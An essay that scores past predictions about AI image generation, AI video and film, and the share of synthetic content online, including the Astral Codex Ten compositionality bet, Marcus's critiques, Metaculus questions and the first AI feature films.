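| Prompt | Imagen, September 2022 (Alexander) | Imagen, September 2022 (Surge AI) | DALL-E 3, January 2024 (Surge AI) | Imagen 3, December 2024 (Alexander) | GPT-4o, June 2025 (Alexander and Gwern) |
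|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: a woman in a library, on her shoulder a raven with a key in its mouth | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Oil painting: a man in a factory looks at a cat in a top hat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Digital art: a child crosses a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3D render: an astronaut in space holds a fox wearing lipstick | No | No | No | No | Yes |
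| Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holds a red basketball | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Alexander soon thought he had won his bet. In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (Astral Codex Ten, September 2022), he gave DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion no points, Google's Parti two and Imagen three. Imagen did not generate images of people, so the prompts asked for robots. Alexander gave the benefit of the doubt to the pixel-art farmer, which was a robot in a little hat.

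Alexander's readers did not accept his claim to have won the bet. Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a company that collects human ratings for AI developers, had his staff examine the pictures, and they accepted only the one of the cat. The llama had no proper bell on its tail. The robot barely looked like a farmer, the setting barely looked like a cathedral, and the ball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and let the bet continue.

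Chen tried again after OpenAI released DALL-E 3. *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024) reports that five raters accepted nine of DALL-E 3's ten cat pictures, two of its ten farmer pictures and none of its others. All 50 of Midjourney's pictures failed. Users of a prediction market had put the chance of a win by the end of 2023 at 62 percent, and some were outraged at the verdict.

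Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that a reader ran the bet's five prompts through GPT-4o on June 1, 2025, and that it got all of them right at the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. Alexander dates this version of GPT-4o to May 2025, but *An Empirical Study of GPT-4o Image Generation Capabilities* (2025) had already tested its images in April. In one of the study's comparisons, only GPT-4o showed a ragdoll cat walking towards a Labrador, as the prompt required.

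### Best of ten, and other problems of judging

The bet needed much less reliability than it seemed to. Suppose a system gets one picture in ten right on every prompt, and that its attempts are independent. Its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

and its chance of passing at least three of the five prompts is about 77 percent. A system that fails nine times out of ten would therefore usually win. DALL-E 3 got 11 of its 50 pictures right and still lost, because nine of the eleven were cats.

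In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, Marcus (2022) complained about this generosity when Alexander first claimed victory. He wrote that no schoolchild gets ten tries at every exam question. He also objected that five prompts were far too few and that Alexander had tried several systems and celebrated the best one. He recommended Winoground, a set of 1,600 items in which a system has to match two pictures with two captions that use the same words in a different order. People got about 90 percent right, and no system tested did much better than chance.

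Some of this criticism is wrong. The terms allowed Alexander to choose the best system. Marcus's comparison with five lucky coin flips also fails, since a program that ignored grammar would not put a top hat on a cat half the time. Winoground tests whether a model can match captions to images, which is a different skill from generating images. But Marcus was right that three passes out of five prompts, each judged on the best of ten images, are weak evidence that a system has mastered compositionality. Alexander replied that he had claimed only "some evidence", and accepted that Marcus had a point about how sure anyone should be after five examples. He also denied that Google had tricked him, because he had begged people there to run his prompts.

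The person with money at stake counted three successes and outsiders counted one, a large gap for a test whose terms looked concrete. The switch to robots made the disagreement worse because nobody had agreed in advance what a robot farmer looks like. The prompts were also ambiguous. For example, the top hat could belong to the man, although most of Chen's raters thought it belonged to the cat.

Chen's best idea was to show two pictures that almost matched the prompt to people who had not seen it, and ask them to describe what they saw. They said the fox in one picture was floating near the astronaut, so the astronaut was not clearly holding it. In the other, they took the red patch at the fox's mouth for a cherry or a tongue. A judge who knows the prompt can persuade himself that it is lipstick. Conwell and Ullman had suspected a similar effect when raters judged pictures of "a robot helping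 a robot" fairly generously, and had proposed the same remedy.

A wide margin also makes scoring easier. In 2025, Gwern had to judge whether the basketball was red, and accepted it because the whole picture had a yellow tint. The images for the other four prompts were correct, so this decision did not affect the result.

### Marcus's later tests

Marcus kept trying new versions of his old examples. In *Race, statistics, and the persistent cognitive limitations of DALL-E*, about eighteen months after DALL-E 2 came out, he called DALL-E 3's pictures vastly better but thought the core problem was the same. The system struggled to show a Black doctor treating white patients. In his view, it was following the statistics of its training pictures and had no model of the scene to link the words to the image.

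In *It's like déjà vu all over again*, Marcus added a bowl of cherries to the horse and astronaut to make the prompt new, and DALL-E 3 failed. Google's Gemini produced the right scene in one picture out of three, after much prompting. Marcus concluded that there had been no progress on compositionality.

That conclusion was wrong, at least for DALL-E 3. In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) reran the prompts from Conwell and Ullman's study on DALL-E 3, rewording prompts that it refused. DALL-E 3 did better than DALL-E 2 on every relation they could compare. For "on", "near" and "in", raters accepted more than 80 percent of DALL-E 3's pictures, compared with less than 40 percent of DALL-E 2's.

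Fu and colleagues also found the weakness that Marcus had been describing. Acceptance fell when they reversed a prompt to make the scene unlikely, such as a rabbit chasing a tiger, and it was low for most prompts that combined two relations. Marcus was right that image generators handled unusual scenes poorly, but he should not have treated such scenes as a measure of all progress.

In *Image generation*, Marcus tested Google's Imagen 4 three years after his original essay. He found it much better at lettering, but it failed all four attempts at a horse riding an astronaut. It also struggled with a watch showing 3:20, probably because watches in advertisements usually show 10:10. He acknowledged that OpenAI's o3 did better on some of his old examples, so he asked ChatGPT for a tree on top of a monkey. It drew a tree growing out of the monkey and identified the error, but couldn't correct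 it.

These trials were few and hand-picked, like Marcus's GPT-3 examples, so they don't show how often the model fails. His later forecasts are no easier to score than the early ones. He and Davis wrote only that a robust link between language and the visual world "may require altogether new approaches".

### Image generation in 2026

By 2026 the leading systems could handle most of the simple requests that DALL-E 2 got wrong. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that the best scores on GenEval, a test of objects, colours, counts and positions, rose from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT Image 2 at 81 out of 100 on GenEval2, a successor test.

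Hu and colleagues then wrote 801 prompts meant to be as hard as possible. One asks for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun, another for 23 dice that add up to 131. Under their strict rule, a picture passes only if it meets every requirement. They tested image generators as well as language models that drew by writing code for a web page.

| Type of prompt | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 | GPT-Image-2.5, prompt rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code |
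|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettering | 41.5 | 30.4 | 62.2 | 65.4 |
| Scenes contrary to common knowledge | 27.8 | 23.0 | 33.0 | 38.4 |
| Quantities and measurements | 17.1 | 13.2 | 24.3 | 40.8 |
| Physical consistency | 13.1 | 8.1 | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| Space and perspective | 11.2 | 18.4 | 12.5 | 26.7 |
| All nine types | 23.9 | 14.9 | 33.0 | 40.5 |

The scores are percentages of prompts. Hu and colleagues selected difficult prompts, so the scores don't measure performance on ordinary requests, but they do bear on Marcus's argument. In 2022 Neyshabur had to find the right words for Imagen by hand. Four years later a language model could do the rewording, and it more than doubled the score of GPT-Image-2.5. This supports Marcus's view that much of the trouble lay in the link between the language and the picture. It counts against the view that the trouble would last until researchers abandoned large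 models trained on data, since the improvement came from another such model.

The repair was only partial. The score fell when prompts about space and perspective were reworded. Drawing with code worked better on those prompts, perhaps because the program has to specify where each object goes, which is something like the intermediate step Marcus found missing. The pictures drawn with code were less attractive.

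After winning the bet, Alexander gave GPT-4o a harder prompt, with a fox in lipstick holding a basketball and reading a newspaper while a raven with a key sat on its shoulder. GPT-4o didn't get it quite right. He thought the answer might be a system that draws part of a picture, checks it against the prompt and continues. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* describes a similar approach, a workflow of cooperating AI agents that raised one set-up's GenEval2 score from 31.71 to 52.56, and to 65.43 when GPT-6 did the agents' work. GPT Image 2 still scored higher without the workflow.

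Image generators have improved least at handling negation, such as a request to leave something out. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) tested this in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* by generating pairs of pictures, one with a thing requested and one with it excluded. They used three vision programs to estimate how strongly the thing appeared in each picture, then subtracted the second estimate from the first to get a score. A score of 1 means the generator followed the instructions perfectly, and 0 means the exclusion made no difference. GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image scored about 0.09, and three open models scored below 0.04.

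Those figures look worse than they are because many of the requested things appeared only faintly to begin with, so there was little to remove. The systems clearly ignored the exclusion in 8 to 19 percent of cases and partly followed it in another 9 to 25 percent. OpenAI has also released newer generators since GPT-Image-1.5.

*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer result from eleven open model set-ups. For colours, accuracy was 85 percent on requests like "a red cup" and 31 percent on requests like "a non-red cup". Images that left out the cup counted as failures. The 2022 request for a woman without a handbag might therefore still produce a woman with one.

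Word order can also still cause errors. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) documents pictures in which mentioning the same things in a different order swaps their roles, such as which of two people is standing and which is sitting.

### Hands and lettering

In 2022, people pointed to errors in a picture's hands and lettering as evidence that it was machine-made. Forecasters could predict either that these errors would persist or that they would be fixed, so scoring a forecast requires working out when it would have been right.

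DALL-E 2 wrote gibberish when asked to include text in images. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) asked it for two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, then used the resulting gibberish as prompts. One string, "Apoploe vesrreaitais", tended to produce birds. Ramesh and colleagues had already suggested that the gibberish arose because the system's tokens obscured how words are spelled, a problem engineers might be able to fix.

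A forecast from April 2022 that lettering would still be unreliable at the end of 2023 was right, because DALL-E 3 had not solved the problem. A forecast that lettering would still be gibberish at the end of 2025 was wrong, as even Marcus's trial of Imagen 4 shows. The forecast "fixed within a year" was too optimistic by at least a year and probably two.

Whether image generators have now fixed lettering depends on the standard. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey from April, still describes lettering as the weakest dimension for nearly all the systems it covers. A month later, *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) reported that GPT Image 2 scored about 96 percent on long passages and got 90 percent of words right on pictures with several separate pieces of text. If errors were independent, a 90 percent system would get every word of a five-word sign right 59 percent of the time. That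 rate is workable for a designer but not for a sign-maker who prints the first result.

Predictions about hands are harder to score because the available evidence describes the errors but doesn't give a rate for the best systems. *HandEval* (2025) reports that extra and missing fingers "frequently occur" even in advanced generators, and mentions a supposed photograph of a child earthquake survivor who appeared to have six fingers. *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (May 2026) still lists extra and missing fingers among the natural errors of image models. A 2022 prediction that hands would be dependable by the end of 2023 was therefore too bullish, and it was right to expect occasional bad hands in 2025. Judging how bearish it was to expect *mostly* bad hands would require an error rate.

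### Scoring the claims

| Claim | Made | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander: a system will pass at least three of the five prompts by June 1, 2025 | June 2022 | Right |
| Vitor: no system will | June 2022 | Wrong, too bearish |
| Alexander: such errors will go away with "a few months" of research | By June 2022 | Wrong, too bullish by about two years |
| Alexander: DALL-E 3 will come in "a year or two" and solve them all | June 2022 | Right about the release, too bullish about the ability |
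| Prediction market: 62 percent chance of a win by the end of 2023 | 2023 | No win; Brier score 0.38 |
| Marcus: systems without grammatical structure won't be fully sensitive to grammar | May 2022 | Undated; disputed entry, outside the main score |
| Leivada and colleagues: the failures reflect a qualitative difference from human language | October 2022 | About current systems; disputed entry, outside the main score |

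The even-odds bet shows each side's confidence only roughly. It implies that Alexander put the chance above 50 percent and Vitor put it below, so Alexander's Brier score is under 0.25 and Vitor's is over 0.25. The third row uses the end of 2022 as the date for "a few months". The signed error is then −2.4 years against the final verdict, or about −2 years against the Imagen 3 pictures that Alexander graded himself.

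Alexander won the bet, but nearly everything else he said about timing was too optimistic. He won because the deadline he accepted was much later than the date he expected, so the result alone makes him look better at forecasting dates than he was.

If the first disputed entry counted, Marcus would be right, since no system in 2026 is fully sensitive to grammar. But the word "fully" makes the prediction easy to get right, because a single failure is enough. A reader of his essay in 2022 might well have expected such systems to fail the five prompts for longer than three years. Marcus didn't say so, and he called Vitor's version the weakest form of the hypothesis.

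Claims that the software could *never* draw something need the same care. An illustrator who said in early May 2022 that no generator would ever draw a horse riding an astronaut would have been wrong by the end of the month, because Neyshabur got the picture by rewording the prompt. If the illustrator meant that a client couldn't rely on getting the picture by simply asking for it, that was still true with Imagen 4 three years later.

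## Predictions about AI video and film

The Metaculus question *When will a generative model produce a realistic 2-minute video* (2019) opened in September 2019 and specified a video of at least 256 by 256 pixels. By the time it closed to new forecasts at the end of 2021, 74 people had answered. Their median date was January 29, 2023, and the middle half of the forecast ran from June 18, 2022 to December 31, 2023. Few predictions about AI video from those years are this precise. The question was still unresolved in August 2025, probably because deciding what counts as "realistic" takes so much judgment.

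### Two minutes of video

The forecasters expected a huge improvement. In March 2021, *Predicting Video with VQVAE* reported predicting real-world video at 256 by 256 pixels, a higher resolution than anyone had managed before. The paper's opening example shows the 4th, 9th and 16th frames of a clip, while a two-minute video at 24 frames a second has 2,880 frames.

Researchers achieved the required length before the required picture quality. In 2022, PLAI, a research group at the University of British Columbia, announced a system that continues a video from a few frames. It made a coherent video of 45,000 frames, or 25 minutes at 30 frames a second. Frank Wood, who supervised the work, called it the most impressive AI result he had seen. But each frame was only 128 by 128 pixels, a quarter of what the question required, so the system doesn't count.

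The next candidate is Phenaki, Google's system from October 2022, which could continue a video for minutes as the user fed it new prompts. If it counts, the date falls between the forecast's 25 percent point and its median. Phenaki's paper appeared on October 5, 109 days into that 225-day interval, so its position in the forecast is

25% + (109 ÷ 225) × 25% ≈ 37%

The median was then about four months late, which is a very good forecast. A judge would still have to confirm from the original files that Phenaki's long videos met the 256-pixel limit. The judge would also have to accept a teddy bear turning into a panda as realistic, which I doubt many people would do.

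A stricter judge might choose Kling, a video model from the Chinese company Kuaishou. When Kling launched in June 2024, Kuaishou announced that it could make high-definition videos of up to two minutes, but a launch announcement doesn't show what users get. Two years later, according to FutureSearch (2026), a company that makes forecasts with AI, Kling 3.0 produced about 15 seconds at a time. Google's Veo 3.1 made clips of around 8 seconds, and Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI's Sora 2 gave a range of 1 to 20 seconds.

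| What the judge accepts | First candidate | Position in the forecast | Signed error from the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model extends its own video through a chain of prompts, and recognisable scenes are realistic enough | Phenaki, October 2022 | 37% | +0.3 years |
| The developer announces two minutes at high quality | Kling, June 2024 | Above 75% | −1.4 years |
| A leading commercial system makes two minutes in a single generation | None by mid-2026 | Above 75% | At least −3.4 years |

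The question is when a *model* will produce the video, which seems to allow a model to extend its own footage but not a person to join the best clips in an editing program. If editing were allowed, the two-minute length would mean little, because anyone with enough patience could reach it from four-second clips. The third row is probably too strict, since the question doesn't mention commercial products or single generations, and a research system may have met that standard earlier. On the most natural reading, the Metaculus crowd's forecast was too early by a year or more, and it was good only if "realistic" meant something close to "recognisable".

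A better question would have described the test. Mantic, a site that lists forecasting questions, has one that does this for realistic video of animals. Most of the animal must be visible, with no smoke or blizzard to hide mistakes, and the frame rate must be high enough to judge the movement. The model must also generate something new instead of replaying its training footage. In doubtful cases, the animal must look and move as an ordinary person would expect, but it need not satisfy a zoologist.

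How hard it is to make a convincing video also depends on the subject. A misty landscape can look real for two minutes with little happening in it, whereas a dancer has to get every step right. For The Markup's *How We Tested AI Generated Dance Videos* (2026), journalists gave Veo, Sora, Kling and Hailuo the same style of prompt, and they admit that tailoring the prompts to each system might have helped. They also tried describing each dance step by step, but the results were no more accurate than with simple prompts. If detailed instructions don't help, the weakness is probably in how the systems handle movement, and better wording alone won't remove it.

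### Why single clips stayed short

People who forecast rapid progress in video were right that advances in image generation would help. *Video Generation Models Explosion 2024* (2025) explains that after 2022 researchers switched from working directly on pixels to working on a compressed version of the video, as Stable Diffusion does with pictures. One 2023 system, Video LDM, inserted new layers between those of a finished image generator. The original layers still processed each frame as a separate picture, and only the new layers were trained, learning to align the frames with each other. This let the developers keep almost everything the image generator had learned.

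This improved the look of each clip more than its length. Scientific American's *AI Video Streaming Is Coming. Will It Be Watchable?* describes how Sora compresses a video, slices it into frames and cuts those into small cubes, then relates all the cubes to one another. Longer videos therefore still ran into the memory problem that Make-A-Video faced in 2022, and inconsistencies built up.

One way around this is to generate the video frame by frame, so the system handles only a small part at a time. Tianwei Yin, who helped develop a program that works this way, told the magazine in late 2025 that he expected systems to reach five minutes in 2026 and perhaps an hour not long after. By mid-2026, the leading commercial systems were still far short of five minutes per generation, though Yin may have meant research systems.

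Elmoghany (2025), in *A Survey on Long Video Storytelling Generation*, reviewed 32 papers on long video to find which designs and training methods worked consistently. Even one minute was still an ambitious length that year, when a paper listed in the *'video generation' directory*, an index of work in the field, was titled *One-Minute Video Generation With Test-Time Training*. Anyone in 2022 who expected clip length to improve as fast as picture quality would have been much too optimistic.

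### Joe Russo's "Two years?"

The best-known prediction about AI films comes from Joe Russo, who co-directed *Avengers: Endgame*. Asked at the Sands International Film Festival in April 2023 how many years it would be before AI could actually create a movie, he replied, "Two years?" He was speaking on a panel moderated by Steve Weintraub of the film website Collider. Collider's interview is the original source, and Porzio (2023) quotes the exchange.

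Outlets soon dropped the question mark, and each gave the prediction a different threshold. Winter Is Coming's *Avengers director Joe Russo thinks we'll see a fully AI movie* (2023) reported that Russo expected a fully AI-generated film. According to The A.V. Club's *Avengers*, the film would be so convincing that viewers wouldn't know AI had made it. SlashFilm's *Joe Russo Thinks AI Is The Future Of Storytelling* described it as "nearly indistinguishable" from a regular film. Of the three, only SlashFilm's article included Russo's caveat about stories and games that adapt to each person: "How quickly we get there, I don't know."

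Three years after the interview, Landymore (2026) judged in *Three Years Ago Today, "Avengers" Director Joe Russo Predicted There Would Be* that the prediction had failed, because nothing close to an AI-generated blockbuster had reached cinemas. Landymore is right about blockbusters, but Russo did not mention a blockbuster or a cinema release in his two-word answer.

Russo's deadline was late April 2025. He was right if an "AI movie" is a feature whose pictures come from AI tools, because the 87-minute anime feature *DreadClub* came out in 2024, but wrong if it has to pass for a conventional film. I think his own example is the best guide to what he meant. In it, a viewer comes home and asks the streaming service for a romantic comedy with Marilyn Monroe, and the software makes a competent 90-minute film in which the viewer stars. No system could do that as of December 2026, so on this reading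 his prediction was at least 1.6 years too early.

The penalty should be moderate, because Russo sounded unsure. If a researcher reads "Two years?" as a probability between 40 and 70 percent, the Brier score is between 0.16 and 0.49. The record should also mention that he sat on the boards of several AI companies, as he said himself.

Mustard's prediction needs checking against the recording. Winter Is Coming reports that he expected an AI film even sooner than Russo did. But The A.V. Club quotes him talking about televisions that could put the viewer into an existing film such as *Endgame*, and saying he didn't know the timeline for that. A researcher who used only Winter Is Coming would credit him with a date for an AI film that he may never have given.

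Russo at least gave an answer that somebody could check, unlike Friedberg, who had left his own question about an AI film open.

### The first AI feature film

By December 2026, several companies had made feature films with AI-generated images, and at least two of these films were claimed to be the first. These claims matter for scoring because a careless judge might take a milestone's date from a headline.

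*Gods Don't Give Gifts*, an anthology of four science fiction stories, opened in Los Angeles on December 4, 2026. Its director, Zack London, is known for the AI-generated shorts he posts online as Gossip Goblin. *Sanxingdui*, a Chinese thriller about an archaeologist who has to save a future world from AI, had opened on October 23. The New Indian Express' *China's first AI film hits cinemas, but ticket sales lag* (2026) calls the film *Future Past* in the text and *Future Memories* in the caption to a photo of its poster. A search for only one of these English titles could miss coverage that uses the other.

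| Claim | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *Gods Don't Give Gifts* is the "first-ever fully AI movie" in cinemas | CBS News | Wrong as a claim about the world: *Sanxingdui* opened earlier and had AI voices as well |
| It is the first AI-generated film with a cinema release in the United States | Cheng | Plausible |
| *Sanxingdui*'s makers were "the first to try it" | Jiang Defu of Bona, the production company | Wrong: *DreadClub* came out in 2024 and *Hell Grind* had its London premiere in June 2026 |
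| *Sanxingdui* was the first to get a theatrical release permit | The same | Plausible for China |

Cheng (2026) made the narrower claim about the United States in *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following*. The Hollywood Reporter added two more qualifications, calling the film the first *major* AI feature in American cinemas "as far as anyone can tell". Takahashi (2026), in *Grimes will star in AI film coming to theaters*, called it the first AI film to come to theaters, without any of these qualifications. A small release that nobody reported in English could still disprove any of the claims that still stand.

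"Fully AI" also overstates AI's role. According to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026), human actors perform all the voices, people made the music, and about 31 people worked on the film. London said that they worked 60-hour weeks for a year. If all of them did, the film took nearly 97,000 hours of work. The musician Grimes also appears briefly in person, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI made every image, unless the software transformed footage of her.

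The film's producers describe it differently to different people. Edward Saatchi of Fable Studios, the AI company that produced it, told The Hollywood Reporter that the team was presenting it to cinema owners as animation and telling sceptical ones "this is human-made". In November the motion picture academy ruled the film ineligible for the animated feature Oscar because its rules define animation as a human craft. RAND's streaming-film question relied partly on what makers say about their work, which can fail in cases like this one, where a judge could quote the producers in support of either verdict.

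*Sanxingdui* fits the label better, since AI generated the actors, their voices and the backdrops, but it still took nearly 100 people more than two years to make. OpenAI has backed another feature, *Critterz*, which FutureSearch also describes as a heavily human-led production.

A second question on Mantic uses a strict definition. The film must be at least 90 minutes long, and its script, if it has one, must be written by AI. Its pictures and sound must be made without cameras, microphones or actors. It must look and sound as good as a 2022 Hollywood film that cost more than $100 million, and a random survey of 100 people can settle any dispute about that. Viewers must also have to pay to see it. *DreadClub* is three minutes too short, and *Gods Don't Give Gifts* fails because it uses human voices. *Hell Grind* is long enough, at about 95 minutes, but FutureSearch cites reviews that complained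 of a nonsensical plot, jittery pictures and changing accents. Judging by its reception, *Sanxingdui* probably fails on quality too.

### Whether audiences wanted them

On the morning *Sanxingdui* opened, cinemas had scheduled more than 10,000 screenings for the day. Advance sales were about $12,000, and the ticketing platform Maoyan forecast that the film would take less than 150,000 yuan (about $22,000) in total. *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that it had taken an estimated $180,000 by the following Monday. Maoyan's forecast was too low by a factor of about eight, but the film still flopped, earning back 12 percent of its $1.5 million cost. Even if all the money had come from the first day's screenings, they would have averaged $18 each, the price of six of the cheapest tickets.

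AI-generated stories have a huge audience in China, where people watch them on their phones. On Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, AI-generated short dramas drew more than 200 billion views in September 2026. Ganglani cites figures from the Chinese magazine Caixin: at least 120,000 "microdramas" were released in China in the first quarter of 2026, and AI generated over 95 percent of them, compared with almost none a year earlier. The cheapest cost about $3,000 to make.

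Few predictions about AI film fit this result well. People who predicted that audiences would accept AI video were right about a kind of entertainment that few of them had mentioned. The cinema figures support predictions that audiences would reject it, but the 200 billion views count against them. Price surely explains some of the difference. One Chinese social media user thought the film could become legendary if it were free to stream, but said people would not pay to see it at this stage. A bad film also sells few tickets however it is made, and *Sanxingdui* is a single case.

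*Gods Don't Give Gifts* may be a better test, because London already had more than 1.5 million Instagram followers. Its first run lasts only until December 10, and the wide release is due on January 22, 2027. Camp (2026) reports in *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered* that the first audience comments ranged from "bold, unsettling, and deeply resonant" to boring and illogical. No critics had reviewed the film, and Camp notes that nobody can tell whether the commenters had seen it.

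### Charts and critics

Metaculus has one question on when an AI film will reach number one on a popular streaming service and another on when one will win critical acclaim.

| Question | Opened | Date of forecast | Forecasters | 25% point | Median | 75% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number one on a streaming service | May 2022 | October 2025 | 173 | January 2027 | June 2029 | July 2038 |
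| Critically acclaimed | June 2023 | March 2025 | 100 | July 2027 | July 2030 | December 2035 |

None of the features released by early December 2026 comes close to meeting either standard. This is consistent with both forecasts, which gave less than a 25 percent chance of success by then. If each is scored as a forecast of a little over 20 percent for December 5, 2026, the Brier scores are around 0.05. But both forecasts were made in 2025, by people who had already seen three years of progress. Metaculus' *When will an original, wholly AI-generated feature film rank #1* (2022) appeared the month after DALL-E 2, and only the forecasts from its first year and a half would show what people expected before 2024.

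In March 2025 Metaculus' *When will AI wholly create an original, critically-acclaimed feature film?* (2023) still gave 4.4 percent to dates before 2024, even though those dates had passed and the question was still open. Perhaps some members made a forecast in 2023 and never updated it. The crowd on the streaming question gave 5.4 percent to dates after 2199, which in practice means never.

The word "wholly" in both titles could decide the outcome. A film like *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, with a human script and human voices, might top a streaming chart in 2028 and still not count. Forecasters who expected AI pictures to become popular would lose points because the director chose to work with actors. On the streaming question, a service could also push a film to the top of its own chart through heavy promotion, so the result would depend partly on a business decision.

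### A film from one prompt

London told CBS News that making his film was not a matter of "I clicked a button and out came a movie". A market on Manifold, a site where people trade predictions for play money, is about whether AI could do that by early 2028, generating a full, high-quality film from a text prompt. The market's example is a 120-minute crossover of *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*. The film has to be more or less comparable to a big-budget studio production, and the system's existence has to be confirmed, but the public need not have access to it.

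The market fell from 38 percent in May 2025 to 26 percent in April 2026, largely because less time remained, as with the forecasts of an AI-written bestseller. At a constant monthly chance, 38 percent over the roughly 32 months to January 2028 falls to about 27 percent after 11 months without success, so traders had hardly changed their minds about the pace of progress. The two prices will score 0.14 and 0.07 if no such film exists by the deadline, and 0.38 and 0.55 if one does. A collection limited to 2020–2023 needs the market's earliest prices instead, because these two reflect what traders learned later.

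None of the features shown by December 2026 is much evidence of success here, because people did so much of the work. Even *Hell Grind* took thousands of generations and a lot of editing. *The Company Behind AI Film 'Hell Grind' Wants to Teach You How* (Patton, 2026) reports that the film's maker, Higgsfield, later opened its prompts to the public so that other people could learn from them. A person had to write those prompts, reject the bad clips and put the good ones in order.

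Some rough arithmetic shows why it is hard to remove that person. A 90-minute film needs at least 360 clips of 15 seconds. Suppose the system gets each clip right 99 percent of the time, far better than today's filmmakers seem to manage, and that mistakes are independent. The chance of getting through the whole film without a bad clip is

0.99³⁶⁰ ≈ 2.7%

Audiences forgive the occasional flaw in a human film, so this calculation is strict. It is also lenient about continuity, because a perfect clip may still not match the one before it.

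If the system detects every bad clip and retries it once, the failure rate per clip falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and the chance of a clean film rises to 96 percent. FutureSearch considers a system of this general kind the most plausible route to "yes". A language model would write the script, plan the scenes and send instructions to separate generators for video, voices and music, then assemble the results. No single model would need to make a clip longer than a few seconds, so the slow growth in clip length is weaker evidence against this forecast than against the two-minute one.

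FutureSearch nevertheless thought in mid-2026 that success by the deadline was very unlikely, because plot, acting, pacing and sound would all have to reach studio quality at once without a person choosing between versions. It also argued that companies can earn more from tools for filmmakers than from software that replaces them. Cristóbal Valenzuela, who runs the AI video company Runway, said in late 2025 that generating 60 or 90 minutes of video with consistent characters and story still wasn't possible, though he expected it "soon".

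I would put the chance below the market's 26 percent in April 2026, because less time is left and the best feature films so far have trouble with quality even when dozens of people spend a year or more on them. But language models have improved quickly at planning long tasks, and a private demonstration would count under the market's rules. Such a demonstration is the most likely source of a disputed verdict, since a laboratory could make fifty films, show the best one, and say that it came from a single prompt. The rule should therefore require outsiders to choose several prompts on the day and watch the first film made from each.

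## Predictions about synthetic content, deepfakes and creative work

In 2022 Europol, the European Union's police agency, published an estimate that as much as 90 percent of online content might be synthetic (generated or altered by AI) by 2026. This is a consequence prediction, as are the claims that deepfakes (AI-made recordings of people saying or doing things they never did) would upset elections and that illustration was finished as a profession.

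### Where the 90 percent came from

Europol's *Facing reality?* (2022) took the figure from a 2020 book on deepfakes by Nina Schick, a consultant on technology and politics, and gave no other source for it. Around the end of October 2020, Schick wrote in UnHerd that "some experts" expected 90 percent of online *video* to be synthetic within five to seven years. She didn't name them or explain how they had arrived at the number.

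The forecast's date and subject then varied between tellings. In Wiblin and Harris's (2021) podcast interview, *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media*, Schick gave the end of the decade as the date and called the figure a "punchy stat". Riva Media's speaker biography, *Nina Schick author, advisor and speaker, specialising in Generative AI*, attributes a 2030 forecast for all online content to the same book that Europol cited for 2026.

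Victor Riparbelli, who runs the AI video company Synthesia, may have been one of Schick's experts. In *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon*, Riparbelli (2025) recalled predicting five years earlier that AI would generate 95 percent of internet content by 2025. Schick advises Synthesia, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Nina Schick*. That doesn't prove he was her source, but anyone selling AI video had an interest in predicting a large share.

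| Version | Share | Of what | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riparbelli, 2020, as he recalled it in 2025 | 95% | Internet content | 2025 |
| Schick in UnHerd, 2020 | 90% | Online video | Late 2025 to late 2027 |
| Schick to Wiblin and Harris, 2021 | Up to 90% | Online audiovisual content | End of the decade |
| Europol, 2022 | As much as 90% | Online content | 2026 |
| Schick's biography at Riva Media | Over 90% | Online content | 2030 |

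Later writers usually attributed the figure to Europol. In *Sourcing Truth*, Klein (2024) explains that his newsletter took it from the website Futurism, which had taken it from Europol, and that he looked into it again only after a reader objected. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) also presents it as Europol's estimate. A collection of predictions should link all these entries to one unnamed group of experts.

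The estimate was implausible from the start if "online content" includes material published before 2020. Even if every item published from 2020 onwards were synthetic, people would have to publish nine new items for each old one to reach 90 percent, unless old items were deleted. A forecast about *new* content would have been much easier to defend.

### What the measurements count

Several teams have measured how much text on the web is AI-generated, but nobody has measured the synthetic share of everything online. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from Common Crawl, a public archive of regular web snapshots, and estimated that 24 percent of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* puts the share at 10 percent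 for English pages in July 2026, and 35 percent for those dated after ChatGPT's release.

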